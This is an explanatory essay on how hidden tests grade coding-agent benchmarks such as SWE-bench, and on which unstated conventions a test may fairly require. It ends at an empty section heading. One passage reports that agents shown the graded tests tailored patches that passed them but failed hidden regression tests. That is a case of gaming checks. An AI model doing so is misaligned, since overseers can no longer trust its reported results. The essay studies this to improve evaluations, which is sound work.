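# Inferable conventions and grader idiosyncrasies: which unstated requirements a coding task may fairly test

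## How hidden tests grade a coding task

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a software project until it submits a finished change. The companies and researchers who build these agents measure and train them on tasks taken from real projects. A program grades each task by applying the agent's change and running tests that the agent never saw. These tests often check details that nobody told the agent about, such as the name of a function or the wording of an error message. A competent engineer could have worked out some of these details from the surrounding code, but only the person who wrote the test knew the others. Whoever builds such tasks has to decide which unstated details a test may check, and that decision affects what a benchmark score means and what agents learn in training.

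### From a bug report to a task

Many of these tasks begin on GitHub, a site where open-source projects keep their code. A project's files and their recorded history make up its repository. Someone who runs into a fault opens an issue, a public post describing it. A contributor then submits a pull request, which proposes a set of edits (a patch), usually with new tests for it. The maintainers, who decide what enters the project, discuss the proposal, ask for changes and eventually merge it.

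Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues turned this routine into a benchmark, SWE-bench, using 12 Python projects. Later collections have largely kept their method, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes. The builders choose an issue that a merged pull request resolved and restore the repository to its state before the merge. The text of the issue becomes the task statement, and some later collections add their own requirements to it. The pull request's code edits become the reference patch (also called the gold patch), and its tests become the hidden tests that grade every other attempt.

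Two groups of tests grade a submitted patch. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the reference patch is applied, so they show whether the submitted patch fixes the reported problem. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the reference patch, so a submitted patch that makes one fail has broken something that used to work.

A task from SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra, is an example of hidden tests working well. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the input `"(2*x)/(x-1)"` and pasted in the error. The fail-to-pass test calls `kernS` on that string and checks that the result equals `2*x/(x-1)`, so any patch that fixes the reported bug will pass, regardless of how it does so. The developers who vetted the benchmark for OpenAI found nothing wrong with the problem statement or the test.

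The agent receives the statement and the old repository. The tests are easy to withhold because they did not exist yet at that point in the project's history. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, points out that the agent could get them only from a later commit (a later saved state of the project) or from the network. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) blocked the first route by cutting each repository's history at the starting point. Their paper, *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audits SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 training tasks built with the SWE-bench method.

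The agent can still run the project's older tests and write new ones, but passing its own tests may not predict the grade. Both *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) and *ExecCritic* (2026) describe how an agent that misreads an issue tends to write tests that repeat the misreading. In the first paper's experiment on 449 tasks with model-written tests, 50 of the 229 initial patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed those tests then failed the withheld evaluation, as did 58 of 176 from GPT-4o. Many of those patches were presumably wrong, but the counts don't show how many were right and failed because of an unstated requirement.

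There is still good reason to hide the graded tests, because an agent that can see them can tailor its patch to them. When the same experimenters showed the system the real reproduction tests during repair, some of its patches passed those tests but failed the regression tests, which remained hidden.

### From test results to a score or a reward

Grading is all or nothing. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, a patch *p* for a task *τ* scores *R<sub>τ</sub>(p)* = 1 if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes after the program applies it, and 0 otherwise. A benchmark reports the share of tasks on which the agent scored 1. GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when OpenAI released that vetted subset in August 2024. Reinforcement learning uses the score for each patch as its reward. The model attempts a task several times, and training makes patches like those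 that scored 1 more likely.

Because the rule gives no partial credit, one failed assertion (a line in a test that checks one fact) can reduce the score of an otherwise sound patch to 0. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in Moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services for testing. A user asked for pagination, the return of a long list in instalments, in the function `list_accounts_for_parent`. One hidden test also required it in `list_organizational_units_for_parent`, which the issue never mentions. In the records of two training runs, 30 of 40 attempts failed only the test of that second function, and all 30 earned 0. Only one attempt earned a 1, and its patch was the only one that changed the second function. The reward therefore favoured doing more than the user had asked for.

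### What the admission check leaves open

Before a task enters a collection, its builders normally check that the hidden tests pass with the reference patch and fail on the original code. This check filters out tests that cannot run properly in the grading environment and proves that at least one patch can earn the reward.

The admission check proves little beyond that. Let *C* be the set of all patches that correctly resolve the issue as stated, and *A* the set of all patches that the tests accept. With perfect tests, the two sets would be the same. The check covers only two candidates: the reference patch, which should be in both sets, and the unchanged code, which should be in neither. Tests that pass this check may still reject most of *C* or accept many patches outside it.

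Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, measured how much a check of this kind can miss. They had models write test suites for 619 tasks, then ran each suite on the buggy code and on patches from a pool of 82,579 that coding agents had produced. The best configuration's suites failed before the reference patch and passed after it on 59.29% of tasks. They did this and also accepted the correct patches and rejected the incorrect ones on only 9.21%. Developers' own tests may well do better than these machine-written suites, so the 9.21% figure does not carry over to SWE-bench or SWE-Gym. But those collections admit tasks using the same fail-then-pass check that most of the best configuration's suites passed.

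A false negative is a correct patch that the hidden tests reject, so it lies in *C* but outside *A*. A false positive is a wrong patch that they accept. Here, as in Zhang and colleagues' work, a patch is correct if it resolves the problem as the statement describes it and breaks no existing behaviour, whether or not it resembles the reference patch. In one of their false positives, a model's patch to the data-analysis library pandas passed every original test but ignored an argument called `into`.

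Another Moto task is an example of a false negative. A user reported that removing a permission that does not exist raised no error, whereas Amazon's real service raises a `ResourceNotFoundException`. The hidden test checks for that exception and also for the message "No policy is associated with the given resource.", which the issue does not give. A nine-billion-parameter model failed the task in all eight attempts. Zhang and colleagues then added the message to the task statement as a requirement, without changing the test, and the model passed seven times out of eight. The task had met the admission check's standard even before this change, because the reference patch passed the test throughout.

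The dispute over unstated requirements is about false negatives, which are correct patches that the tests reject. Loose tests are also a serious problem, but fixing them means adding assertions, and each new assertion could cause more false negatives.

Unstated requirements are also only one source of false negatives. The grading environment can be broken, so that the tests fail whatever the agent submits, or the statement can contradict the tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the later benchmark SWE-bench Pro, describes a task on formatting tables of contents in which the statement's examples begin with one space but the hidden test requires two. An agent that follows the statement exactly fails. Nobody defends such grading, but omissions are harder to judge because people can have good reasons for leaving things unstated.

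### Hidden instances and hidden requirements

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RELIC*, distinguish two things that a benchmark can withhold, in answer to a possible objection that a test has to conceal something to test anything. They drew the distinction while auditing CooperBench, a benchmark that asks for two interacting features in one code base and runs the official tests for both.

The first thing is a test instance, meaning the particular input, edge case or line of test code. If the public specification requires a program to handle all valid JSON, a common text format for data, then a valid JSON file that the agent has never seen is a fair test. The agent knew the requirement, and a program that meets it will handle this file.

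The second is a requirement. Suppose the specification requires support for two data formats, JSON and CSV, and the hidden test also feeds the program a file in a third, YAML. An agent can implement JSON and CSV carefully and still not support YAML. The test is then measuring performance on a different task from the one the agent was given.

Their remaining example is subtler. The specification requires the program to write an error log, and the test checks for that log but accepts only one exact string. Countless other messages would also satisfy the requirement, and the agent has no way to determine which one the test accepts.

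All of these have counterparts in CooperBench. A task in Outlines, a library for structured text generation, specifies JSON and CSV behaviour, but its test also requires YAML. A task in Click, a library for command-line programs, specifies error handling, and its test requires the words "Editing failed". A task in Pillow, an imaging library, specifies relevant logging, and its test checks for a sentence of the form "Orientation value: 3".

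Du and colleagues check whether the public specification supports what each test enforces. Zhang and colleagues use a more permissive standard and fault an assertion only if passing it requires information that neither the statement nor the repository provides. They explicitly excuse details that an agent could infer from the repository, such as a naming convention. If Click's existing code already used the words "Editing failed" for the same kind of failure, an engineer who looked through it would have had grounds to reuse them, and the test might meet the second standard even though it fails the first.

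### Why tests from pull requests are strict

Hidden tests can be unfair without anyone intending it, because task builders took tests that were good for their original purpose and reused them to grade coding tasks.

A much-discussed example comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a text-processing class, `TfidfVectorizer`, accepted an argument called `copy` but ignored it, and asked whether they had missed something. The report didn't specify a fix, so a developer could make the argument work, remove it, or document that it does nothing. The maintainers chose to deprecate it, which means keeping it for now and warning users that it will be removed. The hidden test therefore requires a `DeprecationWarning` with particular wording, including the version in which the deprecation began (0.22) and the one in which support would end (0.24). OpenAI notes that contributors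 settled on this message only after some discussion in the pull request, which the agent cannot read, and judges the task nearly impossible as written.

The test makes sense for the project. By the time the contributor finalised it, the project had settled what to do, and the test had to accompany only one patch. If the contributor had worded the warning differently, they would have worded the test differently too. Once the test is merged, it fails if someone later garbles the warning by accident, and that person can read it to see why. OpenAI makes the general point in its audit of SWE-bench Pro that issues and pull requests served collaboration among people, often through long exchanges, and that their tests validate one specific change rather than define a standard that is neutral between different solutions.

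The task builders keep the test without the conversation, then run it on patches whose author took no part in that conversation and cannot read the failure message. Zhang and colleagues describe a test of this kind, which requires the project's own wording of a message, as a fair regression test but a wrong reward label. Audits of the main collections repeatedly find many such tests.

On every task, the pass-to-pass tests enforce requirements that the statement does not spell out, and hardly anyone complains. An issue does not list the hundreds of existing behaviours that a patch must leave intact. Engineers take it for granted that a fix should not break them, and the agent can find them by reading and running the code. Hidden tests may therefore fairly enforce at least some unstated requirements, though the wording of scikit-learn's warning looks like one they should not.

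## What makes an unstated requirement inferable

A patch that breaks an existing feature is wrong even if the issue never mentioned that feature, but a patch may be perfectly good even if it words a warning differently from the one scikit-learn merged. The difference depends on the information available to the engineer, which comes from the task statement *S*, the repository before the fix *R*, and a competent engineer's ordinary professional knowledge *K*, such as how Python programs usually report errors.

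*S*, *R* and *K* allow a more precise definition of *C*, the set of correct patches. A patch belongs to *C* if an engineer who has all three could show a reviewer who also has them that the patch meets the requirements in the statement and violates nothing the project relies on. As before, *A* is the set of patches that pass the hidden tests. The tests are fair to correct solutions when every patch in *C* passes, that is, when *C* ⊆ *A*.

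A patch passes only if it satisfies every assertion, so *C* ⊆ *A* holds exactly when no assertion rejects a member of *C*. Auditors can therefore check each assertion separately for unfairness. An unstated requirement is inferable if every member of *C* meets it, and idiosyncratic if the assertion that enforces it rejects at least one member. *C* ⊆ *A* does not rule out false positives, because a test suite that accepted every patch would satisfy it while measuring nothing.

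The size of *C* depends on what the engineer may consult. If the engineer has only *S*, *C* contains every patch that does what the statement literally requires. Adding *R* removes patches that ignore something the project evidently requires, and adding *K* removes a few more. The same test can therefore be unfair on a narrow view of the evidence and fair on a wider one. Du and colleagues take the narrow view, and Zhang and colleagues take the wider one.

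### Discoverable, determinate, binding

An unstated requirement is inferable when it is discoverable, determinate and binding. It is discoverable if the engineer can find evidence for it, determinate if that evidence singles out what the test demands rather than pointing equally well to something else, and binding if departing from it would be a fault rather than a harmless difference. An engineer whose patch fails over a detail that does not meet all three conditions has a valid defence.

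Each of these can fail while the other two hold. Imagine a Python library that reads weather station data. It already has functions for temperature, humidity and pressure, and an issue asks for one that returns wind measurements.

Suppose the maintainers once agreed in a private chat that the library would report all speeds in knots. A function that returned metres per second would corrupt the forecasts of everyone who relied on it. But the library has never handled a speed before, and no file mentions the agreement. A hidden test for knots would enforce a clear, binding requirement that an outsider could not discover.

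Suppose the contribution guide requires every function to raise an error that identifies the station when the station doesn't respond. The rule is easy to find and plainly binding. But the existing functions phrase the error as "Station 12 offline", "no response from station 12" and "could not reach station 12". If the hidden test accepts only "Station 12 offline", the requirement is not determinate, because neither the guide nor the code settles the wording. A test that checked only for the station's number in the message would be fair.

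The binding condition is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the existing functions always return labelled values in alphabetical order, but only because the original programmer happened to type them that way. Anyone can see the pattern and extend it, but no code depends on the order and no maintainer cares about it. A test that compares the printed output character by character will still reject a patch that lists "speed" before "direction".

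Code in real projects often gives mixed evidence of a convention. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects a project's rules before an agent starts work. One of its examples comes from Jinja, a library that generates web pages from templates. Jinja's filters that pick out one element of a list (`first`, `last`, `random`, `min` and `max`) return a special "undefined" value when the list is empty. Looking only at `first` and `random` could suggest that every filter that reduces a list to a single value does the same, but on an empty list `sum` returns its starting value, normally zero, and `join` returns an empty string. `min` and `max` share a helper function, so together they count as only one piece of evidence for the narrower rule.

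A hidden test could therefore fairly expect a new filter to return the undefined value if the filter selects an element, but that expectation would be hard to justify if the filter combines elements. An engineer who had looked only at `first` and `random` would not know about this distinction.

The same system separates requirements from recommendations and from descriptions of what the code does. It does not treat a pattern that occurs once in one of a project's automated workflows as an obligation for the whole repository. It therefore checks whether a pattern is binding as well as whether it exists.

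Another of their cases seems to meet all three conditions. Tiktoken is a library that splits text into the tokens that language models process. Its `encode` function catches an error caused by certain malformed characters, repairs the text and tries again, and a comment in the code explains why. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a coding model, had to add a way of encoding text in chunks. Its patch passed all 18 functional checks, but the new code called the underlying encoder without the repair. An engineer working on that function would have seen the repair and could have reused it. Without the repair, text that the library normally accepts causes an error when a user asks for chunks.

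The task statement asked for the repair to stay in place on the old path but did not mention the new one. Someone could read that as exempting the new path, though it's hard to think of a user who would want that.

### Predictable and required

Suppose 20 engineers each independently write a function that returns the wind speed. Nineteen begin its name with `get_`, as the existing functions do, but only six of them choose `get_wind_speed`. The other 13 use names such as `get_wind`, `get_windspeed` and `get_current_wind`. A hidden test that calls `get_wind_speed` rejects 14 of the 20 patches, even though 13 of those follow the project's naming pattern.

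If those 14 names are all different, the chance that two engineers working independently would choose the same name is the sum of the squared shares of each name, (6/20)² + 14 × (1/20)² = 12.5%. The prefix is highly predictable, but that doesn't make the assertion fair, because the test has to call the full name.

These invented numbers are close to what happens when real people name things. In *How Developers Choose Names*, Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues (2021) gave 234 students and professional developers short programming scenarios. One scenario asked for a name for a constant holding the maximum number of benefits a credit-card customer could earn in a month. Nearly all the names included "max", but only 14 of the 55 people who read the scenario in English gave the most popular full name, and the estimated chance that two of them would choose the same name was 12.7%. The median chance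 across all the naming questions was 6.9%, and *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (2024) reports a median of 6.0%.

The participants had no existing code to imitate, so agreement inside a real project could well be higher. The task's wording also matters. When another 44 people read the credit-card scenario in Hebrew, which gave them no English words to borrow, only three chose the most popular name. An issue that keeps using the phrase "wind speed" would presumably make `get_wind_speed` a more likely choice, even if it contained no proposed name.

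The agreement of 19 of 20 engineers on the `get_` prefix does not by itself make the prefix a requirement. If the library builds its menu of measurements by collecting every function whose name starts with `get_`, the twentieth engineer's `wind_speed` would never appear in the menu, and a reviewer would be right to send it back. But if nothing depends on the prefix and the contribution guide doesn't mention it, `wind_speed` works fine, and the other 19 have only copied a habit.

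Most people can give the same answer without that answer being required. When Feitelson and colleagues asked for a name for the data structure that describes a maze, 28 of 35 people who read the scenario in Hebrew gave the same name, but it would be odd to say that the other seven had made a mistake.

Jinja's contribution guide requires code changes to include an entry in the project's changelog, `CHANGES.rst`. In a task that He and colleagues describe, the model Qwen 3.5 Flash extended the `groupby` filter and passed all 171 functional checks, but left out the changelog entry. Even if 15 of 20 human engineers had also forgotten the entry, it would still have been required, because it is in the guide. But a test that looked for one particular sentence in the changelog would be as idiosyncratic as any other wording test.

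Agreement among engineers is good evidence that they found a pattern and that it implied a single answer. Showing that the pattern is binding requires separate evidence, such as a written rule or code that would break if the pattern weren't followed.

### Why an arbitrary choice can still be inferable

A test may fairly require `get_` even though the prefix was an arbitrary choice, since the library's first programmer could have chosen `read_` or `fetch_`.

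In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of why people can still rely on such choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Lewis defined a convention as a regularity in how members of a group behave in a recurring situation. Everyone conforms to it and expects everyone else to. Everyone also prefers that all of them conform, provided that at least all but one do. There must also be another regularity, incompatible with this one, that they would have preferred everyone to follow if at least all but one followed it.

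Two people, for example, want to have dinner together and can go to either Luigi's or Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they choose the same restaurant and 0 if they don't. Neither restaurant is better, so the choice is arbitrary. But once each expects the other to go to Luigi's, going to Fabio's earns nothing. Driving on the right works the same way. A whole country could have driven on the left, but a lone driver gains nothing by doing so when everyone else drives on the right.

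In Lewis's account, a convention is arbitrary because a different regularity could have served instead, but people can rely on it because they expect each other to follow it. The first programmer on the weather library was free to choose a prefix. A contributor who arrives after a dozen functions use `get_`, and after users have learned to look for it, no longer has that choice.

The scikit-learn warning is arbitrary too, but no established pattern determined its full text. Whatever pattern the project's other warnings followed, the contributors chose this exact wording for one patch, and a test then required it. The problem with the requirement is that an outsider had no earlier examples of the wording to consult, so "arbitrary" is a poor synonym for "idiosyncratic".

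Lewis's account doesn't guarantee that an outsider can learn the convention. His definition requires common knowledge among the group's members, meaning that everyone knows the convention, knows that the others know it, and so on. A coding agent that has just opened a repository lacks this knowledge and has to reconstruct the convention from the files. A rule that five maintainers share but that leaves no trace in the files could be a convention by Lewis's definition, yet the agent couldn't discover it.

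Philosophers also disagree about how conventions become binding. Lewis argued that they tend to become norms because anyone who breaks one goes against what others expect and prefer, and those others are likely to respond with reproach or distrust. Margaret Gilbert accepts that this may happen but points out that it is only a tendency, and that a group could in theory follow a convention without regarding departures as wrong. She also gives the thank-you note after a dinner party as an example of a convention that few people still observe. Contributors may similarly forget changelog entries without anyone concluding that the rule has lapsed.

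Several philosophers treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree. Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman think it depends partly on how likely a given solution was to emerge, and Cailin O'Connor has proposed a measure of that. By this standard, the exact text of a long warning is about as arbitrary as a choice can be, while `get_` is much less so, since many programmers would choose it unprompted. Inferability probably comes in degrees for similar reasons, even though a test can only pass or fail.

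### The definitions in use

Benchmark builders and auditors have published several working definitions of a fair test, which differ mainly in what the engineer may consult. The developers who vetted SWE-bench for SWE-bench Verified followed OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, which contain two scales from 0 to 3.

| Level | How well-specified is the issue? | Do all reasonable solutions pass the tests? |
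|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is "well-specified and it is clear what is required for a successful solution" | "The tests perfectly cover all possible solutions" |
| 1 | There are "some blanks to fill in about the issue" and yet "a sensible interpretation of what is required for a successful solution" | They "cover the majority of correct solutions", though "some unusual solutions may be missed" |
| 2 | It is "vague and there is room for ambiguity", which leaves it "unclear what a successful solution would look like" | "The tests work but some perfectly reasonable solutions may be missed by the tests" |
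| 3 | Without more information, it is "almost impossible to understand what you are being asked to do" | They are "too narrow/broad", or "look for something different than what the issue is about" |

OpenAI uses the scikit-learn task with the deprecation warning as an example of level 2 for the issue and level 3 for the tests. It discarded tasks at level 2 or above on either scale and allowed level 1. It therefore accepted tests that reject some correct but unusual patches, so tasks only had to come close to satisfying *C* ⊆ *A*.

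The two halves of the rubric also rely on different evidence. The annotator rates the issue by imagining an experienced software engineer with full access to the codebase. For the tests, the annotator considers whether all reasonable solutions would pass, but the instructions add that the benchmark only works if the tests avoid "any details that are not present in the issue description". Taken literally, this requirement counts against a test even when the detail it checks is unambiguous from the repository. Two careful annotators could therefore rate the same test differently, depending on which instruction they gave more weight.

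In its July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to the repository so that they could distinguish "reasonable task ambiguity", which nearby code and the project's conventions can often resolve, from "true underspecification". It defines an underspecified prompt as one that leaves out requirements that the hidden tests enforce "and that are not reasonably inferable". It defines overly strict tests as those that enforce "specific implementation details not specified in the prompt" and so fail many functionally correct patches, but it makes no exception for details that can be inferred. A test could therefore count as overly strict for enforcing a detail that the repository settles, even though omitting that detail would not make the prompt underspecified.

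Zhang and colleagues state the exemption most plainly when they write that details "inferable from the repository, such as a naming convention, are not errors". In their examples, a test may not demand an interface that the statement doesn't specify, an exact string, an arbitrary design choice or behaviour beyond the issue. The rule covers whether a solver can discover a detail and whether the repository determines it, but it doesn't separately require the detail to be binding. If labels in the repository always come in alphabetical order, a test of that order could be fair under their definition even if nobody cares about the order.

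*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired edition of that benchmark, uses a stricter definition: a task is valid when its tests pass every solution that satisfies the instruction and fail all others. That amounts to *C* = *A*, with *C* judged by the instruction, and it rules out both false positives and false negatives. The instruction must also state any behaviour that the reference patch adds and a hidden test checks. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cloud-configuration code, requires only that "any valid solution following the prompt will pass the tests". This is *C* ⊆ *A*, but "valid" could exclude a patch that follows the prompt and ignores the project's conventions.

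Suppose the weather library's guide required every function name to be `get_` followed by the measurement's name in the manual, and the manual listed wind speed as `wind_speed`. A hidden test that calls `get_wind_speed` would then be fair by Zhang and colleagues' definition, but unfair by Dan and colleagues' unless the instruction stated the name. Both groups could agree on what the guide says and what an engineer would infer from it, but their definitions differ on whether that evidence should count in deciding if the test is fair.

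### When the statement contradicts the test

All of these definitions deal with gaps in the statement. A contradiction between the statement and the hidden test is a different fault. In the table-of-contents task from OpenAI's audit, `TocEntry.to_markdown()` turns an entry into a line of text. The statement specifies the line's exact spacing, but it shows one space where the hidden test requires two.

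The reference patch for the scikit-learn warning is correct, but the test rejects other correct solutions. In the `TocEntry` case, the reference patch itself departs from the statement. If *C* contains only patches that follow the statement, then no patch is in both *C* and *A*. An agent might pass an idiosyncratic test by a lucky guess, but it can pass the `TocEntry` test only by departing from the statement.

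The test would not be justified even if the rest of the repository used two spaces everywhere. Engineers consult conventions to settle what the instructions leave open, and these instructions left nothing open. Fixing a contradiction also means correcting the statement or the test instead of adding a missing detail.

Dan and colleagues count contradictions separately from unstated requirements. In one contradiction, the task statement declares that a function takes an `Element`, but the hidden test passes it a `Document`. They repaired or discarded 15 of the benchmark's tasks mainly for contradictions and 141 mainly for unstated requirements.

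Some cases are close to the boundary. In a task from vuls, a security vulnerability scanner, the instruction said to fall back on the name of an application's directory. Two agent configurations did so and reported `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. Dan and colleagues class this as an unstated requirement, although it looks like a contradiction because the agents did exactly as instructed. They repaired the task by mentioning that the program should remove the suffix. Their classification seems right, though only just. An engineer could defend `Sample` as the application's name and `Sample.app` as the directory's name, so both patches arguably belong in *C*.

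### Whose competence, and how much time?

A sceptic could object that *C* depends on a hypothetical person. The "competent engineer" might be a maintainer with ten years on the project or a contractor who first opened it this morning, and some requirements that are obvious to the maintainer would not occur to the contractor. Unless someone specifies the engineer, whoever judges the task can include whatever they want in *C*.

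Under its published instructions, OpenAI's annotators imagined an experienced engineer who has the code and the issue text but cannot ask for clarification. For a separate question about difficulty, they were to assume that the engineer "had a few hours to familiarize themselves with the codebase". The annotators were in roughly the same position, since OpenAI chose developers experienced in Python who were not necessarily experts in the project and gave them time to learn each codebase.

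A workable standard is therefore someone who is experienced with the language and the kind of software, is new to the project, and has a few hours to look around and the same materials as the agent. Requiring the same materials excludes the long-serving maintainer, who may remember the pull-request discussion that the agent cannot read. It can also exclude public web pages that a working engineer would open. Dan and colleagues, for instance, block all network access except to the model.

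The number of hours an engineer spends reading the code mostly affects discoverability. They may notice a convention in the neighbouring function within minutes but take a day to find one in a distant module. No amount of reading will show which of the weather library's three error messages the test accepts, or give anyone a reason to care about alphabetical labels. Occasionally, more reading will overturn a conclusion, as when someone who has generalised from Jinja's `first` and `random` comes across `sum`.

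The professional knowledge a task may assume is harder to define. Some of Moto's requirements will seem natural to an engineer who works with Amazon's cloud every day but not to a good web developer. It seems reasonable to assume the knowledge that a project's maintainers expect of contributors, but they rarely write it down. Sometimes the code supplies what a reader lacks, as the comment in Tiktoken does by explaining the malformed characters to someone who has never encountered them.

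There is some evidence that people can apply a standard like this consistently. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, two of the researchers independently judged, for each of 75 assertions, whether the statement or the repository determined what it checked. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They presumably shared an understanding of the definition, so people outside the team might agree less often.

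Disagreements will remain, but the definition limits the harm they do. A patch belongs to *C* if a competent engineer *could* defend it, whether or not most engineers would have written it. If two competent engineers read the same evidence differently and each has a sound defence, both patches are in *C*, and a test that rejects either is unfair. Whoever wants to keep an assertion therefore has to show that the evidence left no reasonable alternative.

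## How a repository shows its conventions

Most of the evidence for an unstated requirement is in the repository. A written rule is stronger evidence than existing code because it shows what the maintainers want from contributors, while the code shows only what earlier contributors did.

### Written rules

The clearest rules are those a program enforces. Many projects configure a linter, which checks code against fixed style rules, and reject changes that fail it. An engineer can run the same linter on a new patch and get the same result as the maintainers. But a linter can only check what someone has written as a mechanical rule. It can check that function names are lower-case, for instance, but not whether a function should be called `get_wind` or `get_wind_speed`.

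Contribution guides cover more conventions, but they are written in ordinary language, so the reader has to work out what each rule applies to. He et al. use the example "For new tests, use pytest", which doesn't require anyone to convert the old tests. Jinja's guide requires tests, updated documentation and a changelog entry. The changelog has a section for unreleased changes, so an engineer knows where the entry belongs.

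Many projects now keep separate instructions for coding agents, usually in a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found at least one of these files in 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories. An estimated 74.4% of projects with such files have a rule about code conventions or quality. Human contributors learn a project's norms through review, as Zarzycki points out, but an agent often starts without that experience, so projects write the norms down. Anyone reading the repository can then find conventions that contributors might previously have learned only through review.

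Some of these rules vary so much between projects that general professional knowledge is no help. Among instruction files with rules on commit messages, 7.4% prohibit crediting an AI agent and 3.5% require it.

In Zarzycki's data, 74.0% of directives in these files give no reason, which makes it harder to judge whether a rule covers a case its author didn't foresee. The origin of a rule can also be unclear. About a third of the projects' instructions contain traces of a generator, a tool or text shared with other projects, or first appeared in a commit marked as AI-assisted. If a model wrote the file by summarising the code, the file adds little evidence that the maintainers care about the patterns it lists. Contributors later edited 81.8% of the instructions, though some of those edits were also AI-assisted.

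Contributors may also ignore a written rule. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) used scripts to check individual instructions against commits that coding agents had made in real projects. The agents complied more often than not, following some instructions consistently and others essentially never. A neglected instruction may still be binding, because these commits show what agents did rather than what maintainers wanted.

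### Tests, neighbouring code and history

An existing test is better evidence of a binding convention than the code it exercises, because it shows that someone thought the behaviour worth protecting, and a patch that changes the behaviour will visibly fail. But existing tests cover existing behaviour, so an engineer who adds something new has to extrapolate from the tests of similar functions. If Moto's tests regularly compared Amazon's error messages word for word, an engineer would know to look up the message for a missing permission, but wouldn't find it in the tests. A test can also enforce accidental behaviour, such as the alphabetical order of the weather library's labels.

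Engineers usually infer how new code should behave from neighbouring functions, especially when a library has matching functions that users expect to work alike. Jinja, for example, has synchronous and asynchronous versions of many filters (an asynchronous one can wait for data without holding up the rest of the program). An engineer who adds an option to one version has good reason to add it to the other.

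Symmetry of this kind doesn't determine how much work a task includes. The two listing functions in the Moto pagination task are obvious counterparts, but changing only the one the user named breaks nothing, though it makes the library less consistent. The symmetry is therefore a weak justification for a hidden test requiring changes to both.

Names are a narrower kind of evidence, since a shared prefix such as `get_` leaves the rest of the next function's name open.

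Commit history is the weakest source, mainly because it includes patterns the project has abandoned. It is most useful when the current code is mixed. If half the functions in a library use one style and half use another, the history may show that every recent function uses the second and that maintainers have been converting the rest. He et al. let their system consult history only to answer a specific question about a possible rule, and never to accept or reject the rule on history alone.

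### From a few examples to a rule

Researchers were inferring conventions from code well before coding agents existed. In *Learning Natural Coding Conventions*, Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2014) presented Naturalize, to their knowledge the first system to infer both naming and formatting conventions. It builds a statistical language model of a codebase to estimate how probable a piece of code is given the code around it, then suggests more typical names and layouts. Ordinary formatters could enforce only hard rules that the project had agreed on in advance, such as a style of capitalisation. Naturalize learned "soft" rules from examples, such as the custom of calling a loop counter `i`.

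A model of this kind can show that a choice is predictable but not that it is required. It also may not show where a pattern stops applying.

He and colleagues' system, RepoNorm, addresses that second problem by treating each possible convention as a hypothesis and looking for cases that contradict it. It records a convention in four parts, written *n* = (*r*, *s*, *c*, *e*). The Jinja convention on empty lists looks like this:

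| Part | What it records | Jinja's convention |
|---|---|---|
| Rule (*r*) | The expected behaviour | Return the configured undefined value |
| Scope (*s*) | The code it governs | Filters in `src/jinja2/filters.py` that select one element |
| Condition (*c*) | When it applies | The input is empty |
| Exception (*e*) | Where it doesn't hold | None needed |

The undefined value is a placeholder for a missing result, and people who use Jinja can configure how it behaves.

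RepoNorm first uses a language model to describe small pieces of the code. According to the model's description of Jinja, the `first` filter catches a `StopIteration` error when there is nothing to return, while the `random` filter catches an `IndexError`. The errors differ because the filters pick an element in different ways, but both then return the undefined value.

The system hypothesizes from these two cases that every filter that reduces a sequence to a single value returns the undefined value when the sequence is empty.

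Next, the system identifies all the code that could confirm or contradict the hypothesis, using a query that lists every function in `src/jinja2/filters.py`. It inspects all of these functions if it can. Otherwise, it inspects a sample and records how many it left out. For each function it inspects, it checks whether the function turns a sequence into a single value and, if so, what it returns on empty input. Searching for the word "undefined" wouldn't be enough, because a function could refer to the undefined value without returning it on empty input.

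The filters `first`, `last`, `random`, `min` and `max` support the hypothesis, while `sum` and `join` contradict it. Functions that don't reduce a sequence to a single value are irrelevant. If the system can't classify a function, it marks it as unknown.

Five filters support the broad rule and two, `sum` and `join`, do not, so a majority vote would have kept it. RepoNorm instead looks for a difference between the two groups and finds that the five supporting filters select an element, while `sum` and `join` combine elements. This is a sensible limit for the rule, because an empty list has a natural sum but no first element. The system narrows the rule to filters that select an element and repeats the check without `sum` and `join`.

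Someone could have kept the broad rule and listed `sum` and `join` as exceptions. That would fit the seven filters equally well, but it would give the wrong answer for a new filter that multiplied the elements. The narrower rule handles the new filter correctly because it is based on the reason `sum` and `join` differ from the other filters.

The candidate then goes through a second round of verification. The verifying model sees the evidence but not the earlier stage's overall verdict, so that the verdict doesn't influence it. It has to allow for `min` and `max` sharing a helper function, and it can add missing conditions. For instance, `last` works only on input that Jinja can read backwards, so a rule that covers every kind of sequence would need that condition added.

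The system also checks the commit history at this step. In one commit, Jinja's developers moved the asynchronous filters next to the synchronous ones and preserved the undefined value on empty input. This suggests they wanted both versions to behave alike, but the system doesn't count the moved code and the commit as independent examples.

RepoNorm finally accepts the rule, rejects it or leaves it for review. It grades the Jinja rule as merely "observed", because only code supports it. Showing that the rule is binding requires a further argument. If someone configures Jinja to raise an error whenever a template uses an undefined value, they would presumably expect a new selecting filter to trigger that error too. A filter that returned zero instead would hide the problem.

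### How often the inferred rules are wrong

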